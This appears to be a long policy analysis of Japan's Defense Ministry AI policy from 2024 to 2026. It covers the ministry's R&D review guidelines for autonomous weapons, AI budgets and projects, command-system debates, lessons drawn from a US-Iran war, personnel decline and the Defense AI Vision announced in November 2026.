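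If the missiles fly at 900 kilometers an hour, about the speed of an airliner, they would need 67 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometers. In that time, a destroyer moving at 30 knots could travel about 60 kilometers, so the missiles may have to search for it and may come across other ships first.

The software would be easy to classify because it steers missiles that carry warheads. The AI in a decoy would probably count as well. Although the decoy itself destroys nothing, it is part of the same system and helps the missiles get through.

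The legal and policy review would depend heavily on what an officer decides before launch. If the officer picks out one destroyer and the missiles choose only their routes and tactics, the human judgment is easy to show. That judgment is still fairly clear if the officer orders an attack on six identified warships and the missiles divide the six among themselves. But if the missiles may attack any warship they find in a given area, the software determines what counts as a warship, and the project could fail A-2. Under A-1, reviewers would also have to ask whether the missiles could recognize a hospital ship, and what they would do if a ferry were sailing beside the destroyer.

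The technical review would raise more awkward questions, such as how an officer could call off the attack 40 minutes after launch because the destroyer has entered a crowded shipping lane. Links between the missiles help only if at least one of them is still in contact with the command post. Engineers could program the missiles to dive into the sea when they lose contact, which is the kind of safety mechanism B-6 requires. But an enemy who learned of it could defeat the whole attack by jamming the link. The ministry gave no rule for settling such conflicts between safety and effectiveness.

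Testing would be difficult too. Most recordings of foreign warships come from peacetime, when their crews are not launching decoys or trying to hide. B-4 also creates a problem specific to missiles, which destroy themselves when they hit. If they hit the wrong ship, investigators would need to know what information the missiles had exchanged, so developers would have to make them transmit records during the flight, over the same links that the enemy is trying to jam.

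### The critics and the ministry's replies

Jiji Press questioned whether reviews by insiders could be objective and credible. Outside AI experts may comment on risk management in the technical review, but the Defense Ministry decides whether a project is acceptable. The Foreign Ministry, which takes part in the international talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), has no role in the reviews. The Defense Ministry answered that it regularly shares discussions and views on these weapons with the Foreign Ministry. This may keep its reviewers well informed about the talks, but it does not make them independent of the projects they review.

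One practical reason to keep the reviews in-house is that outsiders would need access to secret designs. The ministry could still publish a summary of how many projects it reviewed, changed or cancelled, but the guidelines do not require it to.

The guidelines' lack of legal force matters less inside the ministry, which instructs project staff to comply and can stop funding its own projects without a new law. Companies are harder to control because the training data and algorithms that reviewers may need for B-4 and B-5 can be among their most valuable property. The Japan Times noted that the guidelines' effectiveness depends on how much of this information companies disclose.

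The ministry had not settled the question in June 2025. A senior official told Jiji Press that it would look for a balanced approach in talks with the defense industry, including on how to protect intellectual property. The Japan News also reported that the ministry would settle the methods in future discussions with companies. This undercut one of Nakatani's two objectives, because companies did not yet know what they would have to hand over, even though the guidelines set out what the ministry would check.

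### What has happened since

The ministry was using the guidelines by August 2026, at least as a reference. That month ATLA invited proposals for a study of AI for drones that will accompany Japan's next fighter aircraft. In the tender, the ministry estimated the cost at about 602 million yen and asked for results by March 2029. The ministry also cited the guidelines by name and assumed that an appropriate level of human judgment and a responsible chain of command would govern what the drones do.

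The tender explained that this is difficult because people take an unpredictable amount of time to decide, and bad weather or jamming can delay their decision or stop it from reaching the drone. ATLA therefore wanted drones that can respond sensibly to many situations before the human decision arrives, and that can explain their reasons to a pilot in ordinary language. Applicants had to be able to develop software that assesses the situation and chooses actions by itself in air combat with medium-range missiles. The tender did not say whether a drone may fire while it is cut off from human control. If it may, an officer would have to exercise human judgment before the flight.

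The tender called for a transparent system structure and required applicants to keep the ministry's unpublished information secret. It included no explicit requirement to hand over training data or algorithms, but ATLA could still add one when it negotiates the specifications with the winner.

The tender did not mention a review, but one may not have been required yet, because the guidelines mainly apply to prototypes and this study comes before the design of the drone. No review result appears to be public, and it is unclear whether either committee has ruled on any project.

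The ministry's slides give four examples of AI research: a long-endurance uncrewed submarine (fiscal 2019 to 2024), AI for drones (2022 to 2027), the combat-support vessel (2024 to 2030) and a system of uncrewed ground vehicles (2025 to 2027). The submarine project was due to end before the guidelines appeared. The drone and vessel projects had already started, so the ministry could not review them beforehand. It said only that it would decide case by case how to treat projects already under way. The ground vehicles are to carry supplies and patients but also destroy enemy vehicles, so a low-risk label for the whole system would be hard to justify.

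The ministry called the guidelines a "living document" and promised updates. They were still at Version 1 in April 2026, and no later version appears to have come out.

### Where the guidelines stop

The guidelines cover equipment from the first concept to the end of research and development. The last milestone listed for the technical review comes just before operational use. After that, the units manage the risks, and the guidelines do not specify when a commander should use a system, how long to let it run or when to switch it off.

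This is a serious limit for machine learning, because engineers may retrain a model many times after the forces receive it. A missile could pass its last review and then get new software that recognizes ships differently. In the Japanese appendix, the ministry quoted a review question about the effects of retraining during operations, but that question is missing from the review list. The question may be left over from an earlier draft. The guidelines do not specify whether a retrained model must be reviewed again.

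The guidelines also set no procedure for buying finished products. If the ministry develops targeting software with a Japanese company, the guidelines cover the project. If it buys similar software ready-made, there may be no research project to review. The ministry's general promise not to introduce illegal equipment would still apply, but without the milestones and technical questions used to review a development project.

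## 2024 to 2026: what the forces did with AI under the first policy

Japan's Ministry of Defense carries out about 40 separate AI projects a year. At a public budget review in June 2025, a reviewer cited the totals for AI research, training, equipment and systems. By contract value, they were 90.6 billion yen in fiscal 2023, 85.0 billion in fiscal 2024 and 54.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the ministry's published minutes. The fiscal 2025 budget, the first after the 2024 basic policy, was the smallest of the three.

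The official who answered the reviewers did not explain the fall in contract value. A multi-year order counts in full in the year it is signed, so one large order can raise that year's total and make the next year's look low. The fall therefore does not prove that the ministry had lost interest.

The policy had a clearer effect on how Japan's Ministry of Defense presented its plans. The ministry's August 2023 budget request had no chapter on AI, but its August 2024 request, submitted two months after the policy came out, had one.

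### Projects in the seven fields

The table below compares the AI projects in the fiscal 2026 budget, as listed by Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026), with those the ministry requested in August 2026 for fiscal 2027. The ministry sorted only the fiscal 2027 list by field, so the placement of the fiscal 2026 projects is approximate. Amounts are contract values.

| Field | Fiscal 2026 budget | Fiscal 2027 request |
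|---|---|---|
| Target detection and identification | No separate project | AI for ships' optical and infrared cameras (no sum yet) |
| Information gathering and analysis | Automatic collection and analysis of public sources and social media, 4.5 billion yen | Forecasting service for intelligence staff, 3.0 billion yen; research on a satellite that processes data with AI in orbit (no sum yet) |
| Command and control | AI platform on the Ground SDF's closed cloud, 2.5 billion yen; AI platform for the Maritime SDF's main systems, 2.0 billion yen | Decision-support system for the JJOC; "AI Orchestrator" platform (no sums yet) |
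| Logistics | Forecasts of demand for supplies, 1.6 billion yen | The same, 0.3 billion yen plus a sum to be settled |
| Unmanned assets | Ground vehicle linked to drones, 4.1 billion yen; drone to accompany the next fighter, 4.8 billion yen | Drone to accompany the next fighter, 9.7 billion yen plus a sum to be settled |
| Cybersecurity | Decision support during cyberattacks, 3.9 billion yen | Real-time collection of threat information, to counter attacks that use advanced AI (no sum yet) |
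| Office work | AI in teaching, 100 million yen; digitizing war records, 80 million yen | System for handling secrets (no sum yet); AI tools for the ministry's research institute, 10 million yen |

Six of the ten projects in the request have no stated amount because the revision of the three security documents might change their funding. The ministry will set these amounts while the government draws up the budget. They could be large, since the whole request came to 8.9 trillion yen and the final budget could reportedly reach 10 trillion, according to Malay Mail (2026).

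Neither column adds up to the ministry's total spending on AI. The ministry listed the forecasting service under intelligence in fiscal 2026, at 3.3 billion yen, and moved it to the AI heading the following year. The study of anti-ship missiles that communicate in flight is also outside the AI heading, although AI would plan their routes.

The Cabinet Office's list of AI budgets across the government, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, puts the new ground vehicle at about 200 million yen in fiscal 2026, while the Defense Ministry puts it at 4.1 billion yen. The ministry's figure includes payments due in later years, and the Cabinet Office probably counted only the first year's.

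### Software for commanders

In fiscal 2024 the Joint Staff and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began to develop new command-and-control software for joint operations, as part of Japan's program for long-range missiles. The Defense Ministry's Defense Science and Technology Board reported in April 2026 that the software was due to enter use in March 2027 and that the services would hold their trials after that.

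This means most officers will learn how far to trust the software only once it is in service. The board contrasted this with the United States, where software companies have tested such systems with individual units from an early stage. One of them, Anduril, trained the first version of its Lattice system on military research data and simulations, then refined it with data from real use. Japanese officers had little experience of such testing, so the ministry could hardly know how often they would accept a bad recommendation.

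In August 2026, with that software still months from use, the ministry requested money for a decision-support system for the JJOC. The system would combine and analyze data, help select targets and show commanders the current situation. The ministry wants to build it quickly from existing foreign technology while also strengthening Japanese technology, although its science board had urged a domestic system in April. The ministry did not explain how the new system would fit with the Mitsubishi Heavy software. If the two overlap, they could give commanders conflicting pictures of the same battle.

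The AI Orchestrator is meant to manage several AI models and send each task to the one that suits its difficulty and secrecy. For example, a routine translation might go to a small, cheap model, and a classified report to one that runs only on the ministry's own computers. The ministry also wants a highly secure cloud under Japanese control to hold the data for such systems.

Research on command has also continued. The Cabinet Office lists about 3.8 billion yen in fiscal 2026 for a defense study of how AI can speed up decisions.

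### Drones and ground vehicles

The forces received more hardware in this field than in any other, but it is hard to tell how much of it used AI. Japan's Ministry of Defense reported deliveries of two types of reconnaissance drone in March 2025 and a trial in July 2025 of a small drone that carries supplies between land and ships, but it did not describe their software. The fiscal 2026 budget pays for 767 sets of a general-purpose scouting drone, at about 4.6 million yen a set, and for a 2.2-billion-yen trial of controlling several uncrewed aircraft at once. Neither is under the budget's AI heading.

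The science board did not think Japan was badly behind in cheap general-purpose drones. These drones already have basic functions such as autonomous navigation, and the main difficulty is making enough of them. The board noted that results in the war in Ukraine had depended on how fast each side updated existing technology. A country gains little from a sophisticated drone if it can't replace its losses or revise its software within weeks.

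Japan is further behind in drones that fight alongside crewed aircraft. American companies have flown such drones and the US military aims to field them by 2030, while Japan was still studying concepts in April 2026. In fiscal 2026 the ministry is paying for a concept design of a drone that can assess a situation and choose its own flight path. The ministry wants to begin full-scale research and development in fiscal 2027 and to add deception and electronic warfare, so it has requested at least double the current budget.

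The new ground vehicle is at an earlier stage. The ministry wants it to carry supplies, scout and support attacks by itself across rough country, using onboard AI and information from drones overhead.

A lack of money does not seem to have held these two projects back. Japan's Ministry of Defense says it asked for about 4.9 billion yen for the fighter's drone in fiscal 2026 and got 4.8 billion. For the ground vehicle, it asked for 4.5 billion and got 4.1 billion.

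### Generative AI and parliament

The 2024 basic policy named no task for generative AI, but by the summer of 2026 the ministry was using it to help with its work for parliament. Members submit questions beforehand, often late, and officials prepare the minister's answers. Koizumi told reporters on 28 July 2026 that he had spent about 200 hours in parliament during the session and received notice of nearly 800 questions, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. He said generative AI was one of the ways the ministry had made this work more efficient.

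Koizumi did not say which steps the software took over or how many hours it saved. At the June 2025 review, an official had mentioned time saved in drafting parliamentary answers, but only as an example of something the ministry could measure. The risk is that the software invents a figure, nobody catches it, and the minister gives parliament false information.

The ministry also used generative AI for illustrations. It labelled several in its fiscal 2027 budget request as AI-generated, including one of a headquarters where commanders follow events in real time.

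### The 2025 review of the advisory program

The June 2025 review formally covered only the program that buys advice and training. Its budget of 118 million yen in fiscal 2025 equaled about 0.2 percent of the ministry's AI contracts that year. The reviewers chose the program as a way to examine the ministry's larger spending on AI.

In fiscal 2024 the program spent 83 million yen of its 127 million yen budget, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. Mitsubishi Research Institute received 47 million for advice on AI, and Gartner Japan received 33 million for advice and information on technology. Solafune taught the basic and intermediate AI courses for 2.6 million. The program left about a third of its budget unspent, as it had in each of the two previous years.

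The ministry judged the program by four numbers, which it published in the same review sheet. Targets are in brackets.

| Measure | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the ministry received advice | 17 (12) | 17 (12) | 42 (25) |
| AI projects carried out | 30 (30) | 40 (49) | 40 (39) |
| People trained | 230 (230) | 322 (230) | 382 (230) |
| Trainees whose knowledge or skills improved | 83.4% (80%) | 61.4% (80%) | 75.8% (80%) |

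Attendance at the training courses rose by two-thirds, but the share of people who learned something fell below the target and stayed there. The courses cost only about 6,800 yen a head in fiscal 2024, and Solafune had won them with bids at about a quarter and a third of the ministry's estimates. The ministry did not establish whether the low price, the larger classes or something else explains the weaker results.

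The number of AI projects is a weak measure of how much the advice helped, because departments had usually planned their projects before they asked for it. One reviewer called it a leap to treat the projects as a product of the consultants' work, and the official replied that the measure was imperfect. His examples of useful advice were a checklist for managing equipment research, suggestions for AI functions in uncrewed aircraft and methods for testing how well AI performs. The advisers left it to the department running each project to test whether an idea would work on the ministry's data.

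The ministry set no numerical targets for its long-term aims, arguing that the projects the program supports are at too early a stage for a final one. The only achievement it recorded under the aim of expanding AI in the seven fields was adopting the 2024 basic policy.

According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, the reviewers wanted it to show, as far as secrecy allowed, how much its large AI budgets had improved or sped up its work or saved labor. They also asked it to evaluate the AI trials that the policy had encouraged staff to run. Without an evaluation, the ministry would not know which trials to repeat.

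They also doubted that such a small program could both produce specialists and teach the basics to everyone else. One reviewer, who works for a private company, said the budget looked like what her firm spends on staff training. The official insisted that the program had both purposes. The criticism led to no visible increase in the budget. In fiscal 2026 the ministry set aside 40 million yen for AI advisers and 10 million for training.

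### What slowed the forces down

One reviewer asked the ministry what the bottleneck was, and did not get a direct answer. The projects themselves suggest several.

The services still keep much of their data apart. The fiscal 2026 budget includes 67.6 billion yen for a cloud that all the services can use, but it also funds separate AI platforms for the Ground SDF and the Maritime SDF. Separate platforms may make sense because each has to work with the systems its service already has. But engineers may have to adapt a model trained on the Ground SDF's platform before the Maritime SDF can use it, which is the kind of duplication the 2024 basic policy was supposed to end.

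Specialists are scarce, and a basic course does not produce them. The ministry lists the skills and qualifications that each cybersecurity post requires. The official said he hoped to do the same for AI, but that the ministry was working by trial and error because the field was so new. A reviewer suggested bringing in experts from the United States. The official answered that the ministry generally cannot employ foreign nationals, but had begun to get advice from some through contracts with their companies. For fiscal 2027 the ministry requested at least 500 million yen, many times what it has spent on the outside courses, to start teaching data and AI at the forces' communications and cyber school.

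Research is also split among several bodies that work separately, the science board found, even though the ministry has a team for promoting AI. This makes it harder to pass on lessons. If one team discovers that its software mistakes wave crests for small boats, a team working on another ship's cameras may spend months discovering the same thing.

The lack of operational experience makes all of this worse, because the policy's planned retraining cycle depends on data from AI in use.

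### Two outside assessments

Six weeks after the policy came out, *Japan's AI defence policy* (Sharma, 2024), an article for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, described two main obstacles. One was a reluctance since the Second World War to use science for military purposes, which made large companies fear for their image. The other was a bureaucracy that had to work out its rules on security and responsible use.

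Sharma also expected little AI in the most sensitive areas and more in administration and logistics. Two years later, that forecast looks wrong about the ministry's plans, which now include software to help the JJOC select targets. His worry about companies is harder to judge. Mitsubishi Heavy and Fujitsu have taken on military AI work, but Mitsubishi Heavy has built weapons for decades, so the work posed little risk to its image. He put the fiscal 2024 budget for defense AI at 200 billion yen, double the year before. The official total was 85.0 billion yen, slightly less than the year before, so he may have been counting something broader.

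Tomida, the ministry official who wrote for RSIS in February 2025, was more hopeful. She expected the policy to speed up existing research on decision support for units, drones that work with crewed aircraft, and the analysis of public information. All three lines of research have continued, and the drone has moved on to concept design. But she also called the shortages of data and talent severe, and the science board's findings 14 months later suggest that the ministry had not solved them.

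By September 2026 the ministry was saying that the SDF had to expand their use of AI to keep pace with American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026).

### Which aims anyone could check

Some of the policy's aims are easy to test, especially better forecasts of demand for supplies. The ministry has requested money for these forecasts two years in a row, but neither budget document includes a target for their accuracy. The ministry also justified AI for ships' cameras partly as a way to save labor, but did not estimate how many fewer lookouts a ship would need.

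The ministry could also have used a simple measure of coordination between the services, such as the number of data sets that more than one service uses, but it did not include one in the 2025 review.

The effect of AI is harder to measure in command and control. The official told the reviewers that he had no good way to quantify how AI improves the way the forces fight. Speed alone would be a poor measure, because a commander can make a bad decision quickly. Exercises could provide some evidence. For example, the organizers could plant ten false targets among the software's recommendations, then record how many the officers rejected and how long they took.

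Such a test would also check human involvement by showing which officers question the software and which approve whatever it recommends. None of the four measures in the 2025 review does that.

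## Why the ministry reopened the policy in 2026

Koizumi gave two reasons for replacing the AI policy after only two years. In October 2026, he linked the change to the revision of the three security documents. In November, he added that AI is "an area where things change rapidly", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*.

Other pressures had built up over the preceding year. The ruling party had asked the ministry for a broader AI policy, and the ministry's science advisers had found Japan behind the United States. The US military had used AI to choose targets in a war with Iran, and the ministry had calculated that its own forces would shrink sharply. Koizumi is not reported to have cited any of this when he explained the decision, but it is reasonable to infer that these pressures influenced it, because in the same months he and his officials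 used the war and the shrinking forces to argue for more AI.

### The security documents

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi started the revision on 24 October 2025, soon after she took office. She also decided to bring forward the target of spending 2 percent of gross domestic product on defense. The same day, Koizumi convened the ministry's leaders in a renamed headquarters for transforming Japan's defenses. According to the ministry, he told them that Japan's surroundings had changed faster than ever in the three years since the government wrote the documents. China and North Korea were strengthening their forces, Russia was working more closely with both, and other countries were preparing for long wars and the mass use of drones.

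AI was not prominent in the headquarters' early meetings. The headquarters met five times by early March 2026, and Japan's Ministry of Defense listed subjects such as the security environment, "new ways of fighting", personnel and the defense industry. AI may have come up under several of them, but it did not have its own item. At the eighth meeting, in June, Koizumi called using AI to transform the forces' organization and work an important part of the reform. According to the ministry, he wanted AI to lighten people's workload so that they could do the tasks that need a person.

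The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) began its own talks on the documents in November 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Itsunori Onodera, a former defense minister who chairs the party's security commission, spoke of "a major change" since 2022. The party approved its proposals on 9 June 2026, according to Nikkei.

The five-year buildup program still had a year to run. In an assessment dated 3 August 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense judged that the buildup was progressing steadily, but that merely continuing it might not deter a future attack. By the end of August, the ministry was planning to transform Japan's defenses within five years.

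The revision of the 2022 documents explains the timing of the new AI policy better than its content. The 2024 basic policy drew on those documents, so replacing them would leave it out of date, but the ministry could have fixed that by changing a few references.

### The science board and the American strategy

The Defense Science and Technology Board gave a more substantial reason in April 2026, when it compared Japan's command-and-control software with America's. The US military had turned to companies beyond its traditional suppliers, such as Anduril and Palantir, and its units were already testing their software. Japan's software was not yet in use.

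The board described Anduril's Lattice, which combines reports from crewed and uncrewed equipment into one picture of the battle, assesses the threats, proposes targets and sends the commander's decision to the weapons. Image recognition identifies the targets. Other models estimate what the enemy intends, which targets matter most and how likely an operation is to succeed.

Some of these estimates are easier to check than others. An officer can check the software's label for a ship against the photograph, but can't check an estimate of the enemy's intentions that way and may never learn whether it was right. Under the ministry's own 2024 criteria, a task suits AI if it has a correct answer or something close to one, but officers seldom know the correct answer about an enemy's intentions until it is too late.

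The science board wanted Japan to develop and manage its own command system, mainly for reasons of sovereignty, because the system would be central to the country's defense decisions. The board also expected a Japanese system to suit local conditions and threats better. The forces would gain experience with AI early, check whether its support led to good decisions, and use what they learned to improve the software.

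Applying the same reasoning to rules, the board said that the 2025 R&D guidelines should set the conditions for designing and using AI equipment, and that the ministry should revise them as the forces learned from operations. The board was in effect arguing for reopening policy often, although it did not ask for a new version of the 2024 basic policy.

The paper carries a disclaimer that it is not ministry policy, so it is evidence of the advice the ministry was getting rather than of the ministry's decisions.

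The board also cited an American strategy of January 2026 for accelerating the use of AI. By the board's account, the United States had decided to become "AI-first", rebuilding military procedures and organizations on the assumption that AI is available, rather than only adding AI to existing work. For example, a headquarters that produces an intelligence summary every morning could add AI by having software write the first draft. An AI-first headquarters might drop the summary and let commanders query the data at any hour, which would change the jobs of everyone who used to prepare the summary.

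This reverses the 2024 basic policy's advice to start from a problem rather than from AI. That advice protects against buying useless software. But it also tends to preserve existing procedures, because people usually look for problems within the work they already do.

In a second paper, also from April 2026 and with the same disclaimer, the science board described how AI had changed. Chatbots had answered questions, newer models could reason to a recommendation, and AI agents could now plan a task and carry it out with other software. The board used a model of combat by John Boyd, an American air force colonel. In this model, each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that does so faster gains the initiative. The board thought that AI was beginning to lead the whole cycle, and that people at the top of government would concentrate on approving and controlling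 what AI proposed.

The 2024 basic policy barely covers AI agents that gather the evidence, compare the options and prepare the orders before a person sees any of it. An officer still approves the result, but is at much greater risk of automation bias.

### What the ruling party asked for

The clearest request for a new policy came on 19 May 2026, in the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper on AI across the economy and government. An LDP subcommittee wrote that Japan had to use AI in defense and could decide only how quickly and thoroughly to introduce it. The subcommittee warned that if Japan fell behind, its decisions would be slower, its services would work together less well, and its forces would find it harder to operate with those of the United States.

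The party asked the ministry to move to what it called "AI and data centric warfare". The phrase recalls "network centric warfare", an idea from after the Cold War about linking forces through shared information. It also made specific requests:

- The ministry should develop the 2024 basic policy into one that covers military doctrine, training, exercises, purchasing, research and data together.
- It should consider choosing one office to lead the pooling of data and giving that office clear authority.
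- Its purchasing rules should assume that suppliers will update AI models constantly, and should make room for Japanese startups.
- It should review how it trains and assigns people, from field units to research staff.

The request about data addressed a real weakness, since the 2024 basic policy listed no new powers for the official in charge of data.

The ruling party gave no advice on human control of weapons in the defense chapter of its white paper. Elsewhere in the paper, it wrote that the country should not leave everything to AI and that people must know what they are responsible for. The ministry therefore had a detailed request for speed and integration but only general statements about responsibility.

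The party also described how quickly AI was changing computer security. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that it had stopped a large spying campaign in which AI carried out most of the attack. In April 2026 the company withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find many unknown flaws in major software. An attacker with such a model could search for weaknesses on a scale that the forces had not faced in 2024.

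### A Japanese or a foreign command system

The science board and the party disagreed about how much of the technology Japan should make itself. The board wanted a domestic command system, while the party called all-Japanese production unrealistic as a general aim. For some command systems, the party preferred a design that could connect to an ally's advanced software but left Japan in control of the core, including the storage of sensitive data and the rules on who may see it.

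By August the government was considering Japanese AI for the Self-Defense Forces' command-and-control system, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026). The government hoped AI would help commanders decide faster and more accurately, and expected to include the plan in the revised security documents. Three weeks later the ministry requested money for a decision-support system for the Japan Joint Operations Command (JJOC), but that system is to use existing foreign technology.

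These plans are compatible if Japanese and foreign software do different jobs. Foreign software is available sooner, and American software has the added advantage that US forces already use it, but a Japanese system would not depend on a foreign company's permission. The compromise reduces the risk that outsiders will see secret data. It offers less protection if the supplier withdraws the software, because Japan would still have its data but might lose the program that turns them into advice.

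### The war with Iran

Koizumi linked AI policy to current wars at the end of May 2026, during a security conference in Singapore. He told Nikkei that the revised security documents would explicitly cover the forces' use of AI, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. He said recent events made the importance of AI obvious, and argued that even the newest equipment is of limited use to forces that cannot judge a situation quickly and accurately.

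The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. A ceasefire came after about 40 days, according to a study by a Japanese air force officer that Japan's Ministry of Defense published in June. The wider conflict continued, and the ministry examined it for the panel preparing its contribution to the security documents.

In an analysis presented on 4 September, the ministry found that the US military was using AI to select targets and the means of attacking them, and that this sped up decisions and made operations far more efficient, Jiji Press reported. Iran was responding with large numbers of drones and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for Middle Eastern oil. The ministry concluded that the SDF must keep pace with American decision-making. An official warned that cooperation with the US would otherwise be difficult.

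Jiji's report gives the ministry's conclusions but no figures for the time saved, the share of targets that AI selected or the number of mistakes. Other accounts support the claim about speed. US forces disabled about 1,000 sites in the first 24 hours, according to *미국-이란 전쟁 분석* (2026), a study of the war by South Korea's Korea Institute for Defense Analyses. The institute called the conflict the first war in which AI coordinated every step from finding a target to attacking it, in seconds or minutes. In *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* (2026), the Nikkei commentator Akita wrote of a mission that took just over ten minutes.

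The official's worry about cooperation would apply, for example, when American and Japanese headquarters are both tracking a group of enemy ships. If the Americans choose a response in ten minutes and the Japanese need an hour, the Americans will have to wait or act alone, and the ships may have moved by the time the Japanese plan is ready.

It is less clear that faster targeting wins wars. The Korean institute found that Iran had offset much of the American advantage with a dispersed command and drones that cost about one six-hundredth as much as the means of countering them. Precise strikes that killed national leaders did not bring victory either.

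Japan's plans have something in common with Iran's methods. In its June briefing, *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Defense planned for an invader with superior numbers. Unmanned assets would take the lead close to the enemy and inflict heavy losses at sea. The ministry also wanted to use AI, better data systems and stronger communications to make faster and more accurate decisions than the enemy, and it planned to disrupt the enemy's command. Japan can therefore draw at least two lessons from the war, and the ministry's warning about American speed covers only one.

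### Errors and civilian harm

The Korean institute also reported that US forces in the American campaign had accepted a certain rate of error in their AI systems, and that this led to civilian harm. It described a gap in governance after a private AI company refused, on ethical grounds, to allow some military use of its technology. That refusal supports the science board's case for a domestic system, although a Japanese company could also refuse.

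In an attack this large, even a small error rate matters. If 98 percent of 1,000 targets are correct, 20 are wrong, and one of them may be a school or a hospital. Forces hit a new site every 86 seconds on average, so ten officers sharing the checks around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each site. American planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, which would have left more time for checks, but forces that find new targets during a battle do not have that extra time.

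Experts had raised related concerns in Tokyo on 14 May, at a symposium that Koizumi opened with other speakers. They discussed biased data, software that cannot explain its results, automation bias, accidental escalation and uncertainty over who is responsible when something goes wrong. The International House of Japan's *RAIS Inaugural Symposium “AI and Future Warfare” Event Report* says that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. That person must also understand the system's limits and how it can fail, and the forces need suitable training and auditable records. The organizers did not attribute these views to individual speakers, so the report is not evidence of what Koizumi thought. Akita reported a further worry that militaries might decide on nuclear strikes at the same speed.

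In September the ministry called for the greatest possible use of AI "while maintaining human involvement", in Jiji's words. Whether the forces can do both depends on where they save time. If collecting and comparing reports takes 50 minutes and the commander then takes ten to decide, software that does the first part in two minutes cuts the total from an hour to 12 minutes without shortening the commander's time to think. But to match an ally that finishes in five minutes, the commander would have to give up most of that time. Jiji's account of the analysis mentions no minimum time for human judgment, and the 2025 R&D guidelines don't set one.

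### Fewer people

On 23 October 2026, Koizumi told a security symposium in Tokyo that the SDF would lose about 40,000 people by 2035 and 90,000 by 2045, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. He said Japan had to maintain its defenses despite the decline.

The figures match a calculation that Japan's Ministry of Defense published in February 2026. The forces had about 220,000 members at the end of fiscal 2024. The ministry calculated that the number would fall to about 180,000 in 2035 and 130,000 in 2045, a drop of about 40 percent in two decades.

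The ministry projected recruitment by taking the actual fiscal 2024 figure and reducing it each year in line with the population aged 18 to 32, the recruiting pool. That population falls by only about a quarter by 2045, but the forces shrink faster because retirements do not fall at the same rate. The ministry used the current makeup of the forces to estimate normal retirements until 2035, then held them at the 2035 level, so many people leave each year while fewer join.

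The ministry called its estimate "mechanical" because it left out future economic conditions and the effects of recent improvements in pay and treatment. Reports of Koizumi's figures did not include these qualifications. The decline could be smaller if more people join or stay, or larger if civilian employers compete harder for them.

The forces were already short of personnel. They took in 9,724 recruits in fiscal 2024, about 30 percent fewer than ten years before, and some 5,620 members quit before the end of their careers. The shortage was worst in the lowest ranks, where the forces had filled only 60.7 percent of posts, compared with 92.8 percent of officers' posts.

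The shortage is therefore a better argument for some kinds of AI than for others. An uncrewed patrol vessel or automatic lookout cameras could replace junior sailors, but software that proposes courses of action mainly helps commanders and their staffs, whose posts are nearly full. In February the ministry listed its remedies as better recruitment and retention, uncrewed equipment, automation of existing equipment, reorganization and outsourcing. It did not name AI, although much of the uncrewed equipment will depend on it.

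Grant Newsham, a retired US Marine colonel at the Center for Security Policy, an American think tank, told Nikkei in June that Japan should not concentrate on robots, AI and reorganization to make up for a shortage of personnel. He said it should instead make military service a well-paid and respected career, and double the size of its navy and air force. Better pay could slow the loss of personnel, but the ministry had already concluded that personnel measures alone would not be enough. Doubling the navy and air force would also require many more recruits from a shrinking population.

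### Koizumi's statement in October

Koizumi said during a parliamentary debate in October 2026 that the government would review the 2024 basic policy in light of the revision of the security documents. Two Azerbaijani outlets, Report (*Japan to unveil new AI defense strategy*, 2026) and Zerkalo, described the statement in mid-November while relaying Japanese television coverage of his new announcement. Neither quoted the October statement or gave its exact date.

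Report wrote that the review would take account of the planned revision of the security documents, while Zerkalo wrote that it would take account of the revision's results, which suggests that the AI policy would come second. But the ministry published the Defense AI Vision on 27 November, while the government was still aiming to finish the security documents by the end of the year.

The ministry was preparing much of the material for both the AI policy and the draft security documents, so it may have known enough by then to write a policy that fitted the drafts. It still took a risk by publishing the policy first, because the Cabinet has to approve the security documents. If the Cabinet changes the plans for a Japanese command system or unmanned assets, the ministry may have to amend the policy within weeks of publishing it.

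## Koizumi's announcement of 15 November 2026

Koizumi spoke to reporters on a Sunday at Camp Kurihama, a Ground SDF base in Yokosuka, according to *Nhật Bản sử dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report by Vietnam's state radio, VOV. The ministry does not appear to have published a transcript. The best accounts come from Jiji Press, which quoted him directly, and from the Japanese broadcaster TBS, whose report other outlets relayed.

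Koizumi promised new guidelines at the end of the month. TBS reported that they were called Defense AI Vision. Koizumi said they would define how the ministry and the SDF use AI in future, according to a TBS quotation relayed by Zerkalo. Jiji Press reported that the guidelines were for ministry staff and SDF personnel. That is a narrower audience than in 2024, when the ministry also wrote for the public, foreign defense ministries and companies.

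Koizumi acknowledged that the basic policy was only about two years old, but said that AI changes quickly and "we will not hesitate to make a necessary revision." By that reasoning, the new guidelines could be just as short-lived. This makes it harder for companies to plan, since the ministry's research projects often run longer than two years.

VOV added that Japan had to put AI to practical use in operational units, not just set a direction. The outlet did not clearly separate Koizumi's words from its own explanation, so its extra details are weaker evidence than Jiji's quotations.

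Koizumi said the guidelines would have three pillars: people decide and bear responsibility, data become a source of strength, and the ministry balances the rapid spread of AI with greater safety.

### People decide and bear responsibility

Koizumi's remarks about decisions mostly repeated existing policy. The ministry had already asked for human involvement in its 2024 basic policy, and had left the final judgment to people in a footnote about ordinary users. Koizumi made this idea more prominent and applied it to AI in general.

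Responsibility for outcomes was newer. In 2024 Japan's Ministry of Defense had come closest to it in another footnote, which defined "accountability" in the civilian AI guidelines as taking factual and legal responsibility for AI and preparing the conditions for doing so. The 2025 R&D guidelines required developers to define an operator's responsibilities, but they apply to equipment under development. Koizumi's pillar seemed to cover everything the forces use, including ready-made software.

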